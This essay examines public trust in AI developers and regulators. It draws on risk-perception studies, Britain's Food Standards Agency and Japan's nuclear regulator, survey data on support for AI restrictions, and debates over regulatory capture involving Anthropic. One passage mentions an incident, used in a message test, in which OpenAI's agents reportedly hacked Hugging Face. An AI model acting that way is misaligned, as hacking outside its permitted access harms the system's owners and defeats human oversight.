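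General attitudes may well play a large part in how people view AI companies. Democrats and Republicans have moved in opposite directions while judging the same firms. Even a regulator with a perfect record would probably struggle to win over people whose view of AI comes from their politics or from fear for their jobs. But developers' conduct could also shape these attitudes. The associationist account, in which trust follows from attitudes, leaves open whether years of honest or dishonest behaviour can change them.

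Perceived benefit seems to increase acceptance more effectively than trust does, which would help explain why so many people use AI from companies they distrust. Developers may be able to gain acceptance by making their products more useful without making them any safer. If public opposition helps keep developers careful, more useful products could weaken that opposition while the hazard grows. Rising acceptance is therefore weak evidence that AI safety governance is working.

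Trust can also make people more worried. Pauer and colleagues note that people who trust the authorities sometimes see a greater risk because they believe the authorities' warnings, as in some research on climate change. Nuclear operators and food companies generally say their products are safe, but some AI developers and many independent experts say that future models could be catastrophically dangerous. People who trust these developers and experts have reason to become less willing to accept AI and more open to strict rules on it.

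Support for rules may therefore be a better measure of the effects of trust than acceptance of a technology. Most research on nuclear power and GM food measures acceptance, and reveals little about whether people think a regulator has the right to control the technology. But Pauer and colleagues cite three studies, on student loans and environmental pollution, that measured support for a policy. In those studies, trust did matter most to people who felt they knew little, as Siegrist and Cvetkovich had originally proposed for risk. AI safety rules need support from people who cannot judge their technical content, including those who would prefer that nobody built AI at all.

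## Why is trust lost faster than it is won, and have regulators regained it?

General attitudes explain a good deal about whom people trust, but trust also changes with events, and it seems to be easier to destroy than to create. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the asymmetry principle.

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) reported a study in which 103 students read 45 hypothetical news items about a nuclear power plant, 26 good and 19 bad, and rated how much each would change their trust in the plant's managers. Half the students said news that people living near the plant were in worse health than average would have a strong effect on their trust, but only 18.3% said this of news that those people were healthier than average.

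The only good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have legal power to shut it down if they thought it unsafe. Even so, only 38.4% of the students said this would strongly affect their trust. Unlike most of the other good news, the board gives residents' representatives power over the managers instead of requiring residents to believe them.

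Slovic counted only the most extreme ratings. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, averaged all the ratings in the same data. On a scale from −7 to 7, bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07. Bad news still had the larger effect, but only by a factor of about one and a half, a smaller gap than the health items suggest. The students were also predicting how they would react to invented news, and people may react differently to real events.

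### Slovic's four reasons

Slovic gave four reasons why trust is lost faster than it is won. One is that bad events are easier to notice. An accident or a lie happens on a particular day, but it is hard to say how many good events a day of safe operation contains. Another is that people give bad events more weight once they notice them, a tendency psychologists have found in many other areas, including learning and judgements of character.

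Slovic also argued that people find sources of bad news more believable. Siegrist and Cvetkovich later tested this by giving people hypothetical information that a food colouring was either safe or harmful. On average, people trusted the warnings more than the reassurances.

Finally, distrust tends to sustain itself. A resident who distrusts the plant's managers is unlikely to go to their open day, where something might have changed the resident's mind. Distrust also affects how the resident interprets any news about the plant.

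### Does the principle hold?

The last of these reasons creates a problem for the principle, because trust can also affect how people interpret news. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys on the nuclear and food industries. People's reactions depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry. People who distrusted the industry trusted it less than others did after either kind of news, and in the nuclear study they also found bad news more informative than good news.

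Slovic's students may therefore have reacted strongly to bad news partly because many of them already disliked nuclear power. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, examined this by asking 396 people in Britain about news on GM food. Bad news had more effect than good news overall, but people with clear views for or against GM food mostly interpreted the news to fit those views. The asymmetry principle seems to best describe people with intermediate attitudes, who were still affected more by bad news than by good.

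Eiser and White report an experiment in which the asymmetry reversed. They told participants about six good and six bad events in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Participants had a better opinion of the pharmaceutical industry, and good news about it raised trust more than bad news lowered it.

Even a real disaster may change attitudes less than the principle suggests. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people living about 16 kilometres from a nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

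### Some events are more informative than others

Eiser and White also argue that people learn more from news about a policy than from news about a single event, whether the news is good or bad. A policy, such as careful selection and training of staff, affects what happens on many occasions, while a single event may be a fluke. They sorted Slovic's items into policies and events, then ran a small study with items they had written for it.

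| News about a nuclear plant | Change in trust, Slovic's students (scale −7 to 7) | Change in trust, new study (scale −3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Good event | +2.50 | +0.83 |
| Good policy | +3.64 | +1.69 |
| Bad event | −5.10 | −1.55 |
| Bad policy | −4.35 | −1.68 |

In both studies, good policies raised trust more than good events did. In the new study, good policies raised trust as much as bad policies lowered it, so the asymmetry remained only for single events. Managers may therefore gain more trust by adopting rules that bind them than by publicising their successes.

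In another experiment, participants read about managers who had judged a possible danger rightly or wrongly, and who had either told the public or kept quiet. Trust fell heavily only when managers missed a real danger and concealed their mistake. It fell much less when they admitted ignoring corrosion in a storage tank, even though this had led to a toxic release.

Managers gained trust when they shut down the plant and warned residents about an incident that turned out to be a faulty alarm, and they gained more than when they warned of a real danger. Eiser and White call these results preliminary and note that people may be less forgiving of several false alarms in a row.

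Trust could be lost faster than it is won even if people weighed the evidence perfectly. Suppose a resident thinks a plant's operator is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and a cover-up has a 1% chance of coming to light each year if the operator is honest and a 20% chance if it is dishonest. If a year passes with no cover-up coming to light, the resident should put the chance that the operator is honest at 55%. If one does come to light, the resident should put that chance at 5%, and would then need about 14 clean years to get back to even odds. The numbers are invented, but trust follows the same pattern whenever a bad event is rare among honest operators and much more common among dishonest ones. A public that loses trust quickly therefore isn't necessarily irrational or badly informed.

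### Britain's Food Standards Agency

A government that has lost trust sometimes replaces the regulator. Replacing a regulator is a policy rather than a single event, so Eiser and White's results suggest it could restore trust fairly well.

The BSE Inquiry (2000) examined Britain's crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. It found that officials did not conceal the growing scientific knowledge about BSE, but that they repeatedly told people beef was safe and did not tell them when human infection came to seem more likely. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught the disease from cattle. The later Infected Blood Inquiry quotes the conclusion that the earlier reassurance was a significant reason the public felt betrayed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, the BSE report cleared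 the government of deliberate lying but called its campaign of reassurance a mistake.

The agriculture ministry had been responsible for both food safety and supporting farmers. In April 2000 the government moved food safety to a new Food Standards Agency. The National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003) describes how the agency worked at arm's length from ministers and could publish advice without their agreement. The agency held its board meetings in public and put all its research findings on its website. John Krebs, its first chair, wrote in *Science in Parliament* (2005) that between 50 and 100 people usually attended board meetings, and that another 1,800 watched one online.

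Surveys were encouraging. The National Audit Office reports that the share of people confident in the agency's role in protecting health rose from 50% in 2000 to 60% in 2002. Krebs cites a 2003 Norwegian study in which public confidence in food safety was higher in Britain than in the five other countries it covered.

However, the share who were "not very confident" barely changed, falling from 11% to 10%. Over the same period, the share who had heard of the agency rose from 58% to 76%. The agency therefore seems to have gained confidence mainly among people who had not known enough to have a view, and much less among those who doubted it. Most people were also not convinced that it was independent. In 2002 a third thought its information was independent and unbiased, while 28% thought it reflected the government's views and 23% the food industry's.

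The gains seem to have lasted. Atkinson (2010), in *Quarterly public attitudes tracker*, found 63% confidence in the agency in March 2010, five years after an illegal dye was found in more than 550 food products. More recent figures depend heavily on the survey. In the Food Standards Agency's *Food and You 2* (2026), 79% of people who knew something about the agency trusted it to do its job, but the figure was only 60% to 62% in the agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026). A single figure for trust in a regulator can mislead, especially if the regulator chooses which one to publicise.

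It is hard to say how much of the recovery the reform caused. A health minister told Parliament that the old ministry had run no comparable surveys before 2000 (Hansard, 2002). Nobody can therefore compare the agency's figures with its predecessor's, or tell whether trust was already recovering when the agency opened.

The hazard was also receding. The trade publication Just Food reports that the share of people concerned about BSE fell from 61% in 2000 to 45% in 2002. The agency's openness may have calmed some people, but others may have noticed that the crisis was passing. The National Audit Office also noted that, as of 2003, the agency had not yet faced a major nationwide food emergency.

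Wales, Harvey and Warde (2006) argue in *Recuperating from BSE* that supermarkets' growing power over the supply chain, together with the new agency, gave people a different basis for trusting food. Supermarkets have a strong commercial reason to keep unsafe meat off their shelves, and shoppers see the results every week. The agency probably helped, but its success is weak evidence that a new regulator can restore trust without such support.

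### Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority

Japan tried a similar reform after the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, with less success. Trust in nuclear regulation was low even before the accident. *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures* (Poortinga and Aoyagi, 2013) reports that in January 2007 only 19% of Japanese people felt that the rules were sufficient to control nuclear power, and that by July 2011 this had fallen to 9%.

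The old regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Trustworthiness of Nuclear Energy Questioned* (2021), a public body that supported the regulator's inspections had used a checklist almost identical to one the power companies had drawn up, and many of the body's staff had worked for those companies or for reactor builders.

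In September 2012 the government replaced the regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a commission whose legal status protects its decisions from political pressure. The authority publishes records of its dealings with power companies, and it introduced stricter safety rules in 2013. A "no-return rule" bars its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

The separation was incomplete. The environment ministry controls the budget and appointments of the authority's secretariat. The new body also needed experienced staff straight away and took them from other parts of government, so the law allowed exceptions to the no-return rule for the first five years. A new AI regulator could face a similar choice between expertise and independence.

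The authority did become more competent. In 2016 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency criticised its inspectors' technical skills and their limited access to plants. The authority then sent staff to train with the American nuclear regulator, and the reviewers acknowledged the progress in 2020.

The public was still not convinced. In a national survey of 1,200 people in October 2020, 21.3% thought it possible to ensure the safety of nuclear plants in the future, and 29.7% did not. Only 10.7% thought nearby communities had proper emergency plans, while 32.8% thought they did not. In an earlier survey reported by the industry body JAIF, 50.3% said the public had not yet accepted reactor restarts, and only 17.6% would approve of restarting a plant once it met the new standards.

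The Sasakawa Peace Foundation concludes that the new regulator and rules had not restored trust. That seems right, but these surveys did not include the question from 2007 and 2011, so they cannot show whether the reform brought a partial recovery. Trust might also have been even lower without the reform. The regulator seems to have become more trustworthy without many people noticing, since few have any direct contact with its inspectors.

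The research on prior attitudes may help explain why the British reform went better. People in Britain had lost faith in how officials handled one disease, but they still liked food and ate it every day without harm. Many people in Japan had disliked nuclear power for years and had just seen its safety assurances fail, so they had reason to distrust even good news about the new regulator.

### Quiet years and cover-ups in AI

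A year without an AI disaster is weak evidence that developers are being careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year and a reckless one has a 1 in 50 chance. If someone initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either, a year without a disaster should raise their estimate of the chance that it is careful from 50% to only 50.5%. Slovic's students seem to have had a similar intuition, since a year without problems ranked near the bottom of the good news in its effect on trust.

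A concealed incident reveals much more about a developer than a year without reported incidents, because an honest developer would rarely hide one. It is also evidence about the people running the company, who may still be there when the next model comes out. After learning of it, the public can no longer assume that earlier years without reported incidents were free of them. Some developers have already gone back on safety promises, so the public may give them little benefit of the doubt.

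The damage could spread to other companies. Eiser and White found that when one doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, people also lost some trust in doctors in general. A careful developer therefore has a reason to want outside checks on its rivals.

People who keep using AI after a failure may not have forgiven it. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people worked on a classification task with an AI system that made errors for a while and then recovered. Their joint performance with the AI returned to its earlier level, but their reported trust did not. The study measured trust in an AI tool rather than in a company.

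Developers could gain some trust by being openly cautious. The nuclear experiments suggest that trust in a developer might rise if it delayed a model over a suspected danger that turned out not to exist. The effect may not carry over to AI if people suspect that warnings about a model's power are a form of advertising.

A new AI regulator would probably find it easier to win over people with no firm view than people who already distrust the industry. Many Americans say they do not know enough to judge AI's leaders, so the undecided group may be large. But bad news also seems to affect undecided people most, so an early cover-up could turn them against both the regulator and the developer. Governments that want to know whether a new regulator has changed public trust should start surveying it before the regulator opens, which Britain failed to do.

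## Does distrust of developers help or harm AI safety rules?

Distrust of developers can raise demand for AI safety rules that bind them, since people who expect a company to cut corners have a reason to want it inspected. But it can also lower people's belief that any rules will work, since a company that cuts corners may also mislead the inspectors. Survey evidence from the United States suggests that the rise in demand is larger, although it can't show that distrust causes either effect.

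### Trust in companies and trust in government

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. Respondents said how strongly they supported slowing down AI development and banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres needed to train it, and sentient AI.

The measure of trust in companies combined three questions: how much respondents trusted the companies, whether the creators of language models put safety over profits, and whether AI's creators could control all current and future versions of it. The measure of trust in government combined one question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

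| | Slowing AI down | Banning advanced AI | Slowing down, at equal perceived risk | Banning, at equal perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk of AI | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Each number is the difference in support, in standard deviations, when that row's measure is one standard deviation higher and people are alike on the other measures and on characteristics such as age and politics. In the last two columns, the people compared also see AI as equally risky.

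People who trust AI companies more tend to support restrictions less. The difference is modest, at 0.27 standard deviations, or about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale for slowing AI down. Among people who see the same risk in AI, this link is about half as strong, and the link with bans disappears. Distrust of companies may therefore increase support for restrictions partly by making AI seem more dangerous. But people who already think AI is dangerous may also distrust whoever builds it.

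The result for government needs careful interpretation because two of the three questions were about power, not trust. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the coefficient fell to 0.09 for both policies. Respondents seem to distinguish trust from power. They rated their trust in governments at 3.1 out of 7, but their agreement that governments can effectively enforce AI rules at 4.8.

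People who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI down (a correlation of −.28), but the link was positive among people with the same level of trust in companies and AI systems (a coefficient of 0.09). The overall link is negative because people who trusted governments also tended to trust companies (a correlation of .68) and AI systems (.62), and both of those go with less support. Multiplying each of these two correlations by the matching coefficient gives −0.14 through trust in companies and −0.24 through trust in AI. Adding the 0.09 for government trust itself gives −0.29, close to the observed −.28. So a campaign that raised trust in every institution at once might well reduce support for strict rules.

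The same method gives a rough estimate of the two effects of distrusting developers. People whose trust in companies is one standard deviation lower tend to score half a standard deviation lower on the measure of government trust and power, which is associated with about 0.12 standard deviations less support for slowing AI down. But lower trust in companies is also directly associated with 0.27 standard deviations more support, so doubts about government would cancel a bit less than half of that increase. These correlations come from a single survey, so the estimate could easily be wrong, but it suggests that distrust of developers raises support for restrictions on balance.

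However, support for a rule isn't enough to make it work. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that people follow a regulator's policies more readily when they trust the regulator, which makes enforcement more successful. Distrust of developers could therefore help a strict law pass, but make the law harder to apply if that distrust spreads to the regulator.

### An experiment in seven countries

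*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on which kinds of AI regulation people prefer. In December 2025, 14,239 participants in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States chose between pairs of proposals. The features of the proposals varied at random so that the researchers could measure how much each one affected the choice.

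Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Participants made nine choices, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

Participants in seven countries chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time. They also preferred government authorities to technology firms, but only by about 3 percentage points. The preference for government was strongest in China (10 points), followed by Germany (6), the United Kingdom (5) and the United States (3). Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and participants in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, there was also no clear preference between government and firms on AI in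 the workplace.

A gap of 3 points is surprisingly small if people distrust technology companies as much as polls suggest. One explanation is that people care more about what a rule is for than about who writes it. But participants in the experiment were told the purpose of each proposal. Outside an experiment, someone who distrusts a company may doubt that a safety rule it supports is really about safety, so who writes a rule probably matters more than the experiment suggests. The experiment also covered uses of AI that people can picture, such as police facial recognition, rather than the development of frontier models.

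### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked participants how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Trust in technology firms did not significantly predict their answers, so this result does not support the idea that distrust of companies raises demand for rules.

The detailed results in the appendix, however, suggest slightly more support for AI regulation among people who trust technology firms. People with high trust scored 0.13 points higher than people with low trust on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.29. Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a second analysis that compared people who agreed that AI requires regulation with everyone else. In that analysis, the difference was statistically significant, and people with high trust had about 30% higher odds of agreeing.

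Part of the explanation may be that both analyses compared people who see AI as equally risky. People who trust technology firms tend to see less risk in AI (a correlation of −.37), so this comparison leaves out any demand for rules that distrust could create by making AI seem riskier. The same adjustment halved the link between company trust and support for a slowdown in Bullock and colleagues' survey. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even without adjustment, trust in technology firms and support for regulation were almost unrelated in the seven countries (.04), whereas trust in AI companies and support for a slowdown correlated at −.41 in the American survey.

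The wording of the questions seems a better explanation. Someone who admires AI companies can easily agree that AI requires regulation, especially when some of those companies say so themselves, but a slowdown or a ban would cost the companies much more. Trust in companies may therefore have little effect on whether people want regulation, but more on how strict they want it to be and whom they want in charge. Consistent with this, Lundgren and Tallberg also found that participants with high trust in technology firms had a weaker preference for government authority, although they still slightly preferred it.

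Other differences between the surveys could also matter. Bullock and colleagues surveyed only Americans and asked specifically about the safety of AI companies, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in technology companies generally. Asking the same people both sets of questions would help. For now, broad agreement that AI should be regulated does not seem to require distrust of developers, but distrust seems to matter more once a rule would burden them.

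### Wanting rules from officials one distrusts

People who distrust companies often want more government control even when they think the government is corrupt. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) built an economic model to explain why this can be reasonable.

In the model, families raise their children to be either civic or uncivic, and the children may later start businesses. Civic entrepreneurs do no harm, but an uncivic entrepreneur harms everybody else, for example by polluting, and the harm exceeds the value of anything the business could produce. Nobody can tell the two apart in advance, so the public votes on whether to let anyone open a business or to require an official's permission.

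The officials come from the same population, so they are no more honest than anyone else. Civic officials refuse every application because the possible harm is so large. Uncivic officials sell permission for a bribe, which civic entrepreneurs refuse to pay. Uncivic entrepreneurs pay if they expect to earn more than the bribe. The most lucrative bribe is half the value of the best possible business, and half of the uncivic entrepreneurs expect to earn less than that. So even a completely corrupt system keeps out half of the harmful businesses.

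Let α be the civic share of the population and *e* the harm that each uncivic entrepreneur causes, in units where the best possible business is worth 1. Leaving out a tiny bonus that the model gives to civic entrepreneurs, the net value to society is:

- without regulation: 1/2 − (1 − α)*e*
- with regulation: (1 − α)² × (3/4 − *e*) / 2

Suppose *e* is 1.5. If nobody is civic, the net value is −1 without regulation and about −0.38 with it, so corrupt regulation is much better than none. Stopping all new businesses would give 0, so people would want even more control than they have. Aghion and colleagues sum up the view of people in a distrustful society as "Government is bad, but business is worse." If everybody is civic, the net value is 0.5 without regulation and 0 with it, so there is no reason to regulate. The public should prefer regulation whenever more than about 37% of people are uncivic.

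In the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, people with no confidence in major companies scored 0.20 points higher on a ten-point scale of support for the government taking more responsibility. Having no confidence in civil servants made no significant difference (0.03 points), so distrust of officials did not seem to reduce the demand for government. However, the effect of distrusting companies was small, and the question asked people to choose between government responsibility and providing for themselves, so it is partly about welfare.

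Aghion and colleagues also found that more distrustful countries require more steps to open a business. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation across 57 countries, but the pattern did not hold among the poor ones.

The model explains why people might demand AI rules from a government they distrust, but it gives less reason to expect those rules to work. In the model, a corrupt regulator does some good only because the bribes it demands price out weaker businesses. A frontier AI developer has so much to gain that it could probably afford to influence a weak regulator, legally or otherwise. Such a regulator might not stop any developer, and the public could get the rules it demanded without becoming much safer.

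In the model, regulation also lowers trust. People who expect to live among corrupt officials have a reason to raise children who are willing to pay and take bribes, which makes the next generation less trustworthy and keeps demand for regulation high. A society can therefore get stuck with heavy regulation and deep distrust, while an otherwise identical society has little of either.

The evidence for this part is less direct and comes from former socialist countries, which removed many controls around 1990, when trust was already low. By 2000, distrust of civil servants had risen by about 12 percentage points more there than in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and people had become more hostile to competition. The upheaval of those years could explain some of this, although Aghion and colleagues found that unemployment, growth and inequality mattered much less than the transition itself.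 If the finding carries over to AI, removing rules from a distrusted industry may soon lead the public to want stricter ones.

### How much trust should a government aim for?

If distrust of developers makes people more likely to support rules that developers would rather avoid, a government that wants strong AI safety rules has a reason not to reduce that distrust. Whether the government should try to reduce it depends on whether developers deserve it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the goal should be well-placed trust rather than more trust in itself. Well-placed trust means trusting people and institutions that are trustworthy and refusing to trust those that are not.

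Surveys that measure only how much people trust developers cannot show whether that trust is well placed. It would be more useful to know whether people distinguish between developers by their conduct. Young Americans' distrust of nine technology executives ranged from 65% to 81%, which suggests that many respondents do not distinguish much. A developer that behaves better than its rivals may then get little credit for it and so have less reason to behave well.

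Formal checks do not necessarily solve this problem. Brennan (2026), in *Nuclear Power*, applies O'Neill's work to the nuclear industry and argues that audits can make an institution more trustworthy without making people trust it. Audits can also deepen distrust, because each new procedure adds bureaucracy and can make it harder to see who is responsible. An AI developer that publishes hundreds of pages of test results may have done what an auditor asked, but an ordinary reader still can't tell whether anyone would lose their job if the tests were poor.

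*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) reports that the political scientists Busuioc and Maggetti make a similar case about AI. They argue that governance should aim for calibrated trust, based on accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness, rather than as much trust as possible.

Most people will never study a regulator closely enough to judge how far to trust it, but they may still rely on it while remaining sceptical. Walls, Pidgeon and colleagues describe this attitude in *Critical trust* (2004), which drew on 30 focus groups about two British safety regulators, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Railways Inspectorate. They concluded that people's views are too complex to classify as either trusting or not trusting, especially when people know little about an institution.

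Participants viewed the two regulators very differently, even though the organisations were related. EHS Today's *Britain's Occupational Safety Agency Trusted as Risk Regulator* (2003) reports findings from the same research programme that the public understood little of what the HSE did, but trusted it because they saw it as independent of vested interests and willing to publicise safety problems. These findings call for some caution because the HSE published this research about itself. Still, they suggest that people might trust a new AI regulator without understanding how it tests models, provided they believe it is independent and see it raise problems openly.

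The criminologist John Braithwaite goes further and wants distrust built into institutions. According to a summary of Braithwaite's essay, people need trust in their daily lives, but more trust makes betrayal more likely. Braithwaite's solution is for institutions to check routinely for betrayal so that individuals can trust one another more safely. One example is the regulatory pyramid, in which a regulator begins with persuasion and moves up to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence if a company does not cooperate. The regulator can be friendly at first because the company knows the penalties for not cooperating.

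For AI, this would mean that an inspector's access to a model did not depend on anyone suspecting its developer. Officials and engineers could then be fairly open with each other, because neither would have to rely on the other's good intentions alone.

### The cost of pervasive distrust

A serious objection is that too much distrust makes cooperation and honest reporting harder. Kramer and Cook, in *Trust and Distrust in Organizations*, describe a large body of evidence that trust brings substantial benefits within organisations. If officials treat every report of a strange test result as an admission of wrongdoing, a developer's engineers will probably write fewer reports. The evidence on organisations makes this plausible, but it does not show how large the effect would be for AI developers.

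Distrust can discourage honesty if it leads the public to condemn developers almost as harshly for admitting a safety failure as for hiding one. Suppose a developer loses 10 units of money and reputation if it admits a failure, 50 if it hides the failure and someone finds out, and nothing if no one does. A developer that cares only about minimizing its expected loss will admit the failure if the chance of discovery is above 20%. If distrust raises the loss from admitting it to 40, the developer will do so only if that chance is above 80%.

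Routine inspections have the opposite effect because they raise the chance of discovery. Distrust can therefore make developers more honest when it is built into institutions, even though indiscriminate public distrust can make them less so. This largely answers the objection as it applies to Braithwaite's proposal, as long as inspectors can find what a developer hides. It is far from certain that they can do so with frontier AI, because a failure may appear only in internal tests that no outsider knows about.

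Honesty still seems to matter to a distrustful public. In Eiser and White's experiments on nuclear plants, people lost much less trust in managers who admitted a mistake than in managers who concealed one. A regulator could strengthen the incentive to admit mistakes by penalising reported failures more lightly than hidden ones. But people who already suspect that the regulator is too close to the industry may see a light penalty as proof that they are right.

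## Why are safety measures backed by developers suspected of serving developers?

People usually discount claims that serve the speaker's interests and give more credit to claims that go against them. Customers learn little when a butcher recommends the steak, since a butcher with bad steak would do the same, but if he advises against it, he is probably worth listening to.

The psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this idea in 1966. Participants read an argument, attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor, for or against giving the legal authorities more power. The criminal was unpersuasive when arguing for less power, but very persuasive when arguing for more. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken offered the explanation that listeners tend to attribute a message to the facts when they cannot attribute it to the speaker's interests or a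 wish to please the audience.

People have reason to doubt a developer that calls its model safe, because it is selling the model. A developer that calls its model dangerous should be more credible, because it seems to be speaking against its own interest, but its warning can be read in at least three ways. The company may sincerely believe it. The warning may be advertising, because a model that can help attack a power grid can presumably also do a lot of paid work. Or the company may want rules that would burden its rivals more than itself.

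These motives make a warning less informative even if it is sincere. Suppose a developer that believes its models are dangerous has a 90% chance of warning the public, and one that doesn't has a 10% chance. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of developer equally likely should be 90% confident that a developer issuing a warning means it. If publicity and favourable rules raise the insincere developer's chance of warning to 60%, that confidence should fall to 60%.

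### Can anyone tell which motive is at work?

The date of a warning can help readers judge whether it was marketing. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against five developers, collects their leaders' statements about danger. In 2014, Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and in 2015, Sam Altman predicted that it would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". OpenAI did not exist until December 2015, so neither was advertising a chatbot. This makes it more likely that they were sincere then, but it is weaker evidence that their warnings are sincere now that they sell chatbots.

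The complaint also cites the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so this warning is hard to dismiss as marketing. However, the threat of a lawsuit also encourages companies to list every risk their lawyers can think of.

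Some of the industry's investors think the warnings are bad for business. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for fuelling public hostility to AI and opposition to data centres. If Baker is right, the warnings are poor advertising for the industry, though they could still help one company within it.

There is little experimental evidence on how people react to warnings from AI companies. The closest evidence comes from Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), which tested political messages in two rounds. The first script told respondents to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging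 Face, and it had a sizable persuasive effect.

An incident may persuade people better than a warning from executives because they don't have to judge anyone's motives. But the researchers rewrote the script between rounds, while the full extent of the hack was becoming public, so the executives' interests may not explain the difference. A better experiment would give everyone the same warning and randomly vary whether the company issuing it stands to gain from regulation.

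### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Economists have long taken seriously the suspicion that companies want regulation for selfish reasons. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule raises one company's profits by $100 million and costs 100 million customers $2 each. Customers lose twice as much as the company gains, but the company can afford to spend millions to get the rule, while no customer has much reason to fight it over $2.

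Stigler listed what an industry might want from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitutes, and fixed prices. In one of his examples, butter producers wanted to suppress margarine. The closest equivalent to margarine in AI is the open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without paying its developer for each use.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle argued that selfish interests do best when they have moral allies. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023, casting sincere safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives who wanted protection from competition as the bootleggers.

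The comparison explains why a safety rule can attract suspicion even if most of its supporters are sincere. But it doesn't show that the rule is bad, since a Sunday ban might reduce drunkenness even though bootleggers like it. In AI, one company can have both motives. Its leaders may fear a catastrophe and also notice that the remedy would hurt their competitors, and they may not know themselves which motive is stronger.

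Regulatory capture does not require bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out in arguing against a central AI regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a more ordinary route, in which policymakers who know they lack expertise consult experts who work for the dominant companies. It identifies fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that favour capture, and frontier AI has all three.

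### How AI companies influence policy

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information. The interviews record experts' views of what companies do and don't measure how well it works, but the list suggests that much of the influence comes before anyone drafts a rule.

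The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to weak regulation, or none. People who accuse a safety-minded developer of capture fear the opposite, that it will get rules so strict that only it can comply. Both fears fit Stigler's theory, because a company may want strict rules for its rivals and lenient ones for itself. But someone who uses "capture" for both can condemn a developer whatever position it takes.

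Influence over research is hard for outsiders to notice. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. The article's arguments may have been sound, but a policymaker who took it for disinterested academic advice would have given it too much weight.

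### The case against Anthropic

Much of the public argument about regulatory capture concerns Anthropic, which has called for regulation more insistently than its rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

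Anthropic's main reply concerned SB 53, a California law it supported, which makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) pointed out that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he said the company did not want to "even just be accused of stifling competition".

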